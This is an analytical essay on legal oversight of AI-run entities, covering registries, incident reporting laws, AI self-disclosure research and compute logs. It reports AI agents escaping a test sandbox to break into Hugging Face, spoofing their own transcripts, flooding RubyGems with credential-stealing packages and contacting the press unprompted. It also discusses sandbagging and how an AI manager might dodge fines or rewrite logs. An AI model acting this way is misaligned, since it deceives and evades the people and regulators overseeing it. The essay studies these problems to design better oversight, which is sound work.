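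However, the signature rule leaves a gap. Arbel and colleagues hold that without the certificate, the law treats the A-corp as having done nothing. An AI manager planning an illegal training run would therefore do best to sign nothing. It would have to sign to rent chips from a law-abiding supplier, but not to misuse chips the A-corp already had. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by treating everything run on compute an A-corp owns or pays for as the A-corp's own act, even if no one signed for it.

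### Would an A-corp act as one agent?

Nobody would have to examine the AIs' goals to achieve thick identity. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become coherent on their own, because AIs need resources to achieve anything and compute to run. If AIs can hold resources only through an A-corp, an AI with the key has good reason to be careful about sharing it.

Suppose a Claude instance told to book a flight to Istanbul holds the A-corp's key, and an instance told to book one to Copenhagen asks for access. The first instance cannot tell whether the two could cooperate. It might let the second only research car services to the airport, then give it more access if it proved reliable. If the first handed over full control and the second spent everything on Copenhagen, the first could not sue, because it has no legal existence outside the A-corp. A-corps whose managers often make such mistakes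 would run out of money and fail. On this account, the AIs with the most power in the surviving A-corps would share the same goals, so a fine on such an A-corp would set back the goals of the AIs that control it.

This is roughly how human firms work, and it is plausible over the long run. But market selection produces coherent A-corps only after many incoherent ones have failed, whereas a ban on self-improvement has to hold from the start. Selection also favours A-corps that keep their resources, whether by obeying the law or by hiding their breaches.

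A more serious problem is that the A-corp's money belongs to its human owner, who can take it out as dividends and wind the entity up. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. A fine might then cost the AI much less than it costs the A-corp. Suppose an A-corp has assets of 100 and the owner lets the AI manager spend 10 of them as it likes. A fine of 100 takes only 10 from the AI, which is too little to deter a breach worth 40 to it, unless the AI also values the business itself or its future salary.

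An owner could also keep most of its capital in one A-corp and put the risky work in another that has very little. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, and courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital. Lawmakers could instead require each A-corp to hold capital or insurance in proportion to the penalties it might face. That would be more reliable, but it would shut out small A-corps.

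Arbel and colleagues reply to three broader objections. The first is that they treat AIs as people. They answer, in line with Salib and Goldstein's article, that they use "goals" only to describe behaviour. The second is that A-corps would help to finance the delayed attack that Salib and Goldstein's primary duties are meant to prevent. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can see and seize an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would have an incentive to defend the legal order they profit from. But seizure works only while humans can still enforce a judgment, and the claim that other A-corps would help is speculative. The third objection is that A-corps might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps and restrict what they do.

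### Registers, and the duty to check them

Keys and IDs have little use unless outsiders can verify them. Arbel and colleagues want a national registry that lists each A-corp, its owners, its public keys and the limits on each key, such as a $10,000 ceiling or an expiry date. A supplier's software could check a credential in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

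Arbel and colleagues want to require registration of AI agents that take economically significant actions, and to require businesses to check for it. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. A narrower version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care. Many A-corps might register voluntarily, because customers like to deal with someone they can sue. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, buyers of illegal goods prefer anonymity, other buyers would rather not investigate the seller, and an AI could lie about its affiliation.

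Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes two registers. Developers would register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. Agents would go on a public register so that anyone with a claim could find out where to serve legal papers. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, and anyone dealing with an agent would have to check that the agent was registered, so suspending a registration would work as an off-switch.

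Hadfield's scheme does not require legislators to decide first whether AI agents are legal persons. An agent's registry entry could name an accountable human or company. If legislators later let agents sue and be sued, the agent could be held liable itself, though it would then need assets or insurance. Suspension would also work as a penalty for an AI with no assets, if it has something to gain from trade. Threatening to suspend a single agent is more believable than threatening to suspend a model, because suspending a model would cut off every customer who relies on it, and regulators would be reluctant to do that over a late report.

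*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" that would keep all the duties on people. Every agent is registered and tied to a legal person, with its sub-agents listed as child entries. Software beside each agent checks its acts against rules agreed by its operator and trading partners, then allows the act, refuses it or refers it, for instance to a human. The software also sends out a record, so even an agent that ran for thirty seconds leaves an account of what it did and on whose authority. The records depend on every new agent starting with this software attached.

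An agent that copies itself outside the system would have no such record. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials, though the break-in step had been made trivial. They accept that registration would not stop such copies from running on hijacked devices. Registration would make it harder for the copies to buy compute or sell their work, especially as more businesses refused unregistered agents. The architecture is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions.

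### The case for placing every duty on humans

Many scholars see no need for AIs to owe anything. The law professor Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people when AI systems cause harm. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan remark in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to follow it. Developers and most users, by contrast, have names, addresses, bank accounts and records, and the law already binds them.

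According to *Operational Agency* (2026), critics of AI personhood worry most that it would create a "liability shield" for the people who build and deploy AI systems. A developer could set up an A-corp with little money and let it miss its filings, and the regulator would then be fining a company that couldn't pay. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended holding existing persons and companies liable instead.

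The A-corp proposal is open to this objection because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have invested. They answer that courts could still hold owners liable if they used an A-corp for fraud, that negligent developers would stay liable, and that legislators could remove the limit if it worked badly. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that AI systems could have corporate structures if necessary, but only if the limits on liability are transparent and the systems follow the same rules as other companies. The objection is a strong reason to regulate an A-corp's capital and ownership, but it does not rule A-corps out.

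Enforcement is also simpler where the developer has the evidence. An A-corp that runs on a commercial model normally rents access to it, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the A-corp could not hand over a copy even if the law ordered it to. For these models, the duty to provide copies of the weights has to fall on the developer.

The main reply is that humans cannot see or control every decision of a long-running agent. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law may hold Wal-Mart liable if its managers were careless, but it also punishes the employee, who knows his own plans and can easily stop himself. Reviewing every decision of an AI agent would remove most of the benefit of using one. Arbel and colleagues argue that making a human pay deters nobody when no human could practicably have prevented the harm. This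 goes too far, because a company that pays for every harm its agents cause, preventable or not, has a reason to run fewer agents and choose safer ones.

But existing law does not always make the company pay. Noam Kolt, one of Chan's co-authors, has pointed out that a principal's liability can depend on how much control it has over its agent, so an operator might avoid liability by not controlling its AI. Blycha and colleagues would address this by requiring operators to record in advance what each agent is authorized to do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that scholars look to product liability and to unjust enrichment, which would make companies give up wrongful profits, but finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, will test how far current law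 reaches.

The Wal-Mart argument is also weaker for record-keeping than for conduct, because a developer can build a system that records its agent's decisions even though it cannot foresee them all. Those records are less likely to show the purpose of a computation or what the agent did on another company's machines, so a duty on the AI itself would add the most in those two areas.

Some agents may have no traceable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares them to ships, which a court can arrest when it cannot reach the owner, and suggests that courts could seize an AI's operating funds in the same way. It would grant such agents a form of legal personhood for this purpose. But Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that suits against things do not make the things responsible. In the American case *United States v.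 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court could take possession of the casks, but the casks were not liable for anything. A court could likewise freeze an ownerless AI's funds without recognising it as a person. The law would have to give the AI duties of its own before a court could penalise it for failing to file a report.

### Parallel duties

Lawmakers could divide the duties among several parties. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports a hybrid proposal by the scholar Baeyaert to give AI limited legal recognition in particular fields and keep ultimate liability with humans. A sensible division would assign each evidence duty to the party able to perform it. The developer would supply copies of the weights. The A-corp would record what it used its compute for and answer regulators' questions, and its owner would keep it registered and funded.

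Even without creating A-corps, legislators could impose some duties on AIs by treating them as what O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. But if such an AI owned nothing, someone else would have to pay the fine for a missing log.

When parties share a duty, each can blame the other, so each should be responsible for its own part regardless of what the other does. If the developer had to pay for every breach that an A-corp's log revealed, it would profit from supplying models that log badly. Arlen and Kraakman found the same problem with employers. Fining the developer only for its own missing or false records avoids this problem.

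A second set of records helps little if both sets come from the same source, as they might if the developer owned the A-corp and stored its logs. Someone must also keep the records after an A-corp closes, or its owner could dissolve it to get rid of the evidence. The developer could keep them, but if it also owns the A-corp, the registry would be safer.

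## Disclosing information to regulators

A regulator can question an A-corp about a breach only if the regulator has some reason to suspect one. Public companies, which Salib and Goldstein take as their model, must disclose information about themselves even when no one suspects them of wrongdoing.

### How public companies report

An American public company files a long report every year, with audited accounts, and a shorter one every quarter. It must also normally file a notice within four business days if it goes bankrupt, changes its auditor or loses its chief executive. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, makes these filings public.

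Many other disclosure rules apply only to "material" facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether an event that may never happen is material depends on both its probability and its size. A modest chance of a merger that would end the company's independence can be material, even though the certain purchase of a few delivery vans is not.

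After the Enron scandal, Congress added personal certification in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must each sign every annual and quarterly report, stating that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. Under a related criminal provision, an officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the officer acted wilfully.

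The company can also be liable, but what investors have to prove depends on the document. Under the main anti-fraud rule, they have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. When a company sells new shares to the public, it is liable for material errors in the registration documents even if it made them innocently.

### Whether mandatory disclosure works

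Until 1964, these rules mostly covered companies listed on stock exchanges. Congress then extended them to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the over-the-counter companies that the law affected most with listed companies that it did not affect. Between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, the affected companies' shares outperformed the listed companies' shares by 11.5 to 22.1 percent, after adjustment for the usual influences on share prices. An affected company's shares also gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around its announcement that it had begun to comply.

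Investors evidently thought the rules were worthwhile. The three economists could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders, who would have found it harder to enrich themselves under the rules. Earlier, George Benston (1973) found no measurable benefit to investors from the disclosure rules of 1934. All of this research measures returns to shareholders, who have a financial reason to read what companies file. It provides little evidence of how well a government office would use reports that nobody trades on.

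A second line of research estimates how much fraud persists in companies that already report. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. The economists compared how often frauds came to light at these companies and at others. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, then dividing the rate at the other companies by the rate at the former clients gives the share of frauds that normally comes to light.

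That share was about one-third, even though these companies were already filing quarterly reports and paying for audits. The true detection rate may be lower, since the new auditors probably missed some fraud. The economists estimated that 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent. In the earlier worked example, an AI had assets of 100 and stood to gain 40 from a breach. At a detection rate of one-third, its expected penalty would be about 33, which is less than it would gain.

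The same economists had already studied who exposes fraud in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Among cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, the SEC exposed 7 percent, auditors 10 percent and employees 17 percent. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed a good many. An A-corp run entirely by AIs has no human employees who might alert a reporter. If its filings to the regulator are confidential, journalists can't use them to find fraud either. The public-company model would therefore probably work less well for AIs than for companies, unless something replaces those informants.

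### What developers must report now

Developers of the largest models already face a version of this regime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a "frontier" model, defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate.

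Urgent reports are due only after a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

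"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much this definition leaves out. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the four categories and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out three of them. The fourth depends partly on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish the task, which is unclear. The test was designed to elicit hacking, but not the hacking of a real company. It would be hardest to show that the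 incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot settle such questions without the investigation that the report is meant to start. Even a mandatory report would only have to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. It need not cover how hard the environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice or whether anything similar had happened before.

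New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's definition of an incident but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking and enforcement powers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act's incident reports contain the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, and private parties cannot sue under it. Illinois also copied the definition. Its ban on false statements takes effect in January 2027 and its incident reporting requirement in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Lawmakers said the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the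 American AI market, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported, so the states' rules may work as a national standard.

| | Incident reports due from | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
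| **New York RAISE Act** | January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| **Illinois SB 315** | January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| **EU AI Act** | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The European Commission's AI Office |

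The European duty has a different gap. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators defined that term for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, before they added rules for the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at Hugging Face fits none of these categories well, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

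The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed does the same, but neither document binds companies or courts. Read literally, the Act also applies only to models placed on the European market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal. A second model, which OpenAI released publicly while the incident was under way, made it easier to apply the Act to the breach.

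OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It later filed a report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, though nobody had shown any measurable harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. One company's practice over a few months is weak evidence, but a regulator could not have predicted from the text of the law which of the three incidents OpenAI would report.

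California may widen its own definition, though none of the proposed changes are law yet. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes that would add "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations, released on November 18, include wider incident reporting and independent safety testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

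No federal statute imposes comparable duties either. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. A federal law would still need workable definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years later.

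### What an AI would report

The contents of an A-corp's regular report would depend on its primary duties. A regulator needs to know about the A-corp's capabilities and weights to check the ban on unsupervised self-improvement, and about its assets to check the ban on investing in weapons or political influence.

The A-corp could report its capabilities as results on a fixed set of tests, so that regulators can spot a sudden jump from one quarter to the next. An AI can do badly on purpose, so someone else would have to run at least some of the tests. The list of assets would include money, chips owned or rented, large contracts and stakes in other companies. It should also cover any A-corp under the same control, as a parent company's accounts include its subsidiaries. Otherwise, an A-corp could keep its chips in a sister company and report none.

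The number of copies is harder to report, because instances start and stop all the time. A count on the last day of the quarter would miss a thousand instances that ran for one night mid-quarter. The largest number running at once and the total chip-hours would be more informative.

The A-corp could report changes to its weights by listing a hash of every version it used. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. The hashes would show that the weights had changed without revealing the weights, but they would not show what the change did. An A-corp that rents a commercial model would have to get the hashes from the developer.

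An AI could easily write all this up every hour, so the regulator's capacity to read limits how often it should report. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argue that for companies, disclosing important information matters more than disclosing often, and that more events should count as material. This suggests that an A-corp should file fairly short regular reports and have a long list of events that require an urgent one.

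#### Events that cannot wait

Under securities law, information is material if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The natural counterpart for an AI is information about its power and conduct that a reasonable regulator would want to know. If this were the only test, an AI could easily evade it by splitting one large upgrade into fifty small ones and judging each of them immaterial. The AI would also be making the same judgement that California's law already requires of developers, and it would have an even stronger interest in the answer than they do.

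To avoid this problem for developers, the Institute for Law & AI proposes making certain observable events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. A similar list for A-corps might include any change to the weights that no human approved, any copy of the weights on an unregistered machine, any use of the A-corp's key by an outsider and any chip rental that takes its total for the past 90 days over a fixed limit. The rolling total would catch rentals split into small lots. A materiality rule could cover whatever the list leaves out, much as the institute would have developers report near misses and anything else they consider important to public safety.

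The institute also noticed that SB 53 can discourage developers from assessing risks, because they have to summarise only the internal risk assessments they choose to carry out. An A-corp could similarly reduce what it has to disclose by switching off the software that counts its instances. The institute would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and A-corps would need an equivalent duty.

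Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require only a simple notice at first, with details to follow. An AI can write quickly, so the extra time matters less for an A-corp than for a developer whose engineers are still trying to shut something down. A prompt first notice would also give the AI less time to prepare a misleading account.

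#### Who would certify the report

Certification under Sarbanes-Oxley works by exposing a second party to punishment. A chief executive who signs a false report risks prison, whatever happens to the company. An A-corp's AI manager has no separate legal existence, and its signature already counts as the A-corp's own act, so requiring it to certify reports would add no penalty beyond those the A-corp already faces.

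The human owner could sign instead. Owners cannot follow thousands of instances, but the law does not require chief executives to check every invoice either. Officers certify what they know and that controls exist to keep them informed. An owner could likewise certify that the A-corp keeps logs, that the AI manager cannot edit them, and that someone has tested both claims within the past quarter. An owner who signed without checking would be roughly comparable to a negligent executive. This would make owning an A-corp more burdensome and deter some investors.

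Liability for false statements raises the question of intent, and Arnold and Llerena remark that deception is notoriously hard to define when it depends on the intentions of AI agents. A court could spend years deciding whether an AI "knew" that its report was false. Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by using both standards from securities law. An A-corp would be strictly liable for errors in reporting things it can count, such as chips, money and versions of its weights. For forecasts and judgements, the regulator would have to prove that the A-corp's own records contained information contradicting what it said. Penalties for innocent miscounts would have to be small, since honest A-corps would sometimes pay them.

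#### Who would read it

Public companies report to everyone, whereas Salib and Goldstein discuss disclosure to regulators. California requires some of both. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. They may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to the state confidentially, through a portal hosted by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the public will get an annual summary with the names removed.

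There are good reasons to keep disclosures confidential. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its controls could help other agents do the same, and competitors would like to know what an A-corp uses its compute for. But research on corporate fraud suggests that regulators will miss a great deal if only they can read the disclosures. The Institute for Law & AI objects that California's Office of Emergency Services cannot pass incident reports to other developers exposed to the same failure, and has no authority to share the internal-risk summaries at all.

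A reasonable compromise would be to publish an A-corp's assets, owner and record of late or false filings, since trading partners can use these to decide whether to deal with it. Test results, weight hashes and incident details would go to the regulator, which could warn others without naming the source.

Reports might also reduce the danger that each side attacks out of fear of the other. Salib and Goldstein think that repeated trade could build trust between humans and AIs, and they compare it to nuclear agreements in which states regularly exchange and verify information. A run of accurate reports could similarly reassure people. Arms-control treaties usually require both sides to disclose, but an AI would learn nothing from its own reports about what humans intend, so they would do less to reassure it.

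### Whether an AI's reports about itself would be true

Most entries in such a report come from records. An AI can total the chips it rented from its invoices, which takes no special self-knowledge, though it may still lie about the total. Questions about purpose are harder because the AI may not know the answer. If a regulator asks why an A-corp ran a large computation in March, the AI's explanation could be false even if no part of the system was working to deceive anyone.

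#### Admitting misconduct

Some experiments test whether a model mentions a hint that it used to answer a question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares the result with classic psychology experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

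These models had no special training in admitting misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises OpenAI's attempt to provide such training. The model answers a question and then writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession has no effect on the reward for the answer. OpenAI reported that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases.

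The 4.4 percent figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If a model misbehaves in half of all cases, this means it hides about one violation in eleven, but if it misbehaves in a tenth of them, it hides nearly half. A regulator would need to know the share of violations that go unreported.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025), by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan, trains a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The habit of admitting carried over to a different setting, in which models were told to pursue a hidden objective alongside the user's task. Questioning the trained models identified the hidden objectives with a score of 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Questioning untrained models scored zero because they lied. The trained models also revealed between 28 and 100 percent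 of the objective's details.

This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the secret objectives into the prompts, so each model could read its own. An AI that had drifted toward some goal over months of training might have nothing so definite to disclose.

A bigger obstacle to applying these results is that the model lost nothing by confessing, because OpenAI deliberately separated the reward for confessing from the reward for the task. Under a legal duty to report, a truthful report of a breach brings a fine. The experiments therefore give the most support to a system that penalises admitted breaches lightly, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend for other reasons. They don't show how often a model would confess if confessing cost it half of what it owned.

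Some agents have already falsified records, though they had no property to protect and faced no fine. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some of OpenAI's agents successfully spoofed their own transcripts, the logs of what they did, during the Hugging Face incident.

Training for honesty can also interfere with the rest of a model's behaviour, because it usually changes the same weights the model uses for its work. *Split Personality Training* tries to avoid this by keeping the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter cannot alter how the main model behaves. The design is also attractive for a regulator because whoever holds the adapter can decide when to question the system. The design would work only if the AI could not tamper with the adapter.

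#### Knowing its own purposes

Other research tests whether language models have any direct knowledge of their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted concepts directly into a model's internal activity, without changing the text it read, and asked whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept correctly. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, did so in only about 20 percent of trials, even under the most favourable settings.

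Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results demonstrate introspection. They re-examined two kinds of test. In one, models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In the other, models were asked to detect tampering with their internal states, but could not reliably distinguish it from odd changes to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models probably noticed that something was unusual but were not particularly sensitive to what had happened inside them.

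Other findings are also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The results suggested that the model had information an outside observer lacked. In another study the survey covers, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents evidence of a causal link between models' hidden states and their reports about those states. When researchers altered the hidden states but kept the visible text the same, the reports changed accordingly.

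That study counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, draws on that state by an internal route, and arises from a representation of the state itself. The last two conditions have no legal importance, because an accurate report is just as useful to a regulator if the AI worked it out by reading its own logs. The causal condition matters because a report that would have read the same whatever the AI had done is worthless as evidence, even when it happens to be right.

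Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss two examples in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* In the first, a model tried to describe the process behind its own creative writing, and they judged that its account was not introspection. In the second, a model correctly worked out its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is, and they accept this as a minimal case of introspection. But an engineer can look up the temperature. A regulator most needs an AI's own account when no outsider can look up the answer, and the evidence that such accounts are accurate is weakest in those cases.

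Disclosure rules should therefore require AIs to report mainly facts that regulators can check against other sources. It would still be worth asking an AI to explain its purpose, because the explanation commits it to an account that later evidence may contradict. Regulators should treat that explanation with about as much caution as a company's statement that it bought a rival "for strategic reasons".

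### Reports about users

An A-corp's report on itself will often reveal something about its customers. If a drug company hires an A-corp to search for new antibiotics, the A-corp's report on its compute also describes the drug company's research. Banks face a similar overlap. They publish their own financial accounts and separately send the authorities confidential reports about customers whose transactions look suspicious.

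Salib and Goldstein's proposal needs only the first kind. The purpose is to find out whether the AI is becoming dangerous. A duty to inform on users would serve a different aim, and it would make people reluctant to show their medical records or business plans to an assistant that had to look for offences in them. Some would switch to unregistered AIs, which would make the registers less useful for their original purpose.

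Mistakes would also be common. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it sometimes gave the model fabricated evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, access to email and an instruction to act boldly. In some runs, the model wrote to law enforcement or the press without being asked. An agent in that position sees only the files it is given, and someone could plant evidence to cause trouble for a rival. By contrast, an AI that misreports its own chip count mainly harms itself.

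A disclosure law could require an A-corp to describe its own acts but replace each customer's name with a code. The regulator would see that "customer 318" paid for 40,000 chip-hours of model training, and would need a court order to learn who that was. The code would protect customers poorly when the work itself identifies them, as a very large or unusual project might. It would also fail when the customer owns the A-corp, which may be the usual arrangement for a personal assistant.

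## Logging what compute is used for

An A-corp that reports 40,000 chip-hours of model training for one customer needs records to support the figure. The compute log that Salib and Goldstein propose would provide those records.

Compute is worth recording because an AI can do nothing without it. An AI's training and planning both run on chips that use electricity and that somebody pays for, so they leave traces that a human fraudster's thinking does not. Chips are also easy to count, and most of the powerful ones are in large data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, rely on these features to argue that governments should oversee AI through the companies that rent out computing power.

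However, some dangerous acts take very little compute. An AI could threaten an official in a single email, or make itself more capable by rewriting its own standing instructions. A compute log is mainly useful against breaches that need a lot of compute, most importantly training.

### What an entry would contain

Each entry in the log would describe one block of work.

| Field | Example | Who else could confirm it |
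|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 3 March, 02:00 to 08:00 | The cloud provider, from its billing records |
| **Chips** | 200 Nvidia H100s in a named data centre | The cloud provider |
| **Quantity** | 1,200 chip-hours, or about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP | The cloud provider, from the bill and the chips' own counters |
| **Model version** | Hashes of the weights before and after the work | The developer, if it holds the weights |
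| **Declared purpose** | Training a model for customer 318 | Nobody fully, though power readings can show that the work was training |
| **Authorisation** | The AI manager's token and the name of the human who approved the run | The registry and the human |

The FLOP figure assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed in the number format most common in training.

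If the A-corp could describe purposes in its own words, it could label every use "research". A fixed list of purposes would be harder to abuse. It might include answering customers' requests, training a model for a customer, training the A-corp's own model, testing, and producing data for later training. It should also include idle time, because otherwise a missing entry could look like idle time. Since the main primary duty bans self-improvement without human oversight, the A-corp would have to name the human who approved any run that changed its own model.

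The A-corp would sign each entry with its key, so it could not later deny having written the entry. Each entry would also contain a hash of the entry before it. Suppose that in June the A-corp changes entry 500, written in March, from "training" to "idle". The hash of entry 500 would no longer match the copy in entry 501. The A-corp could replace the copy in entry 501, but then the hash of entry 501 would not match the copy in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

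This is not enough by itself, because the A-corp holds the signing key and could rewrite and re-sign everything after entry 500 in a few seconds. To rule that out, the A-corp could send its latest hash to the registry every hour. A rewritten log would then not match the hashes the registry held, and the registry could learn nothing about the A-corp's business from the hashes alone.

Even with chaining, the A-corp can write a false entry, but it must commit to it within the hour, before it knows what evidence investigators will find.

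### A month's rental

Suppose an AI rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Its log gives a purpose for 95 percent of them, which leaves 36,000 chip-hours unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, these come to:

36,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

A task-level log would show the unexplained compute, but a threshold rule would miss it, because it is only about 0.05 percent of California's threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models. Even if the AI had spent the whole month on one training run, it would have reached only about 1 percent of the threshold. At the same speed per chip, a developer would need about 32,000 chips to pass the threshold in 90 days.

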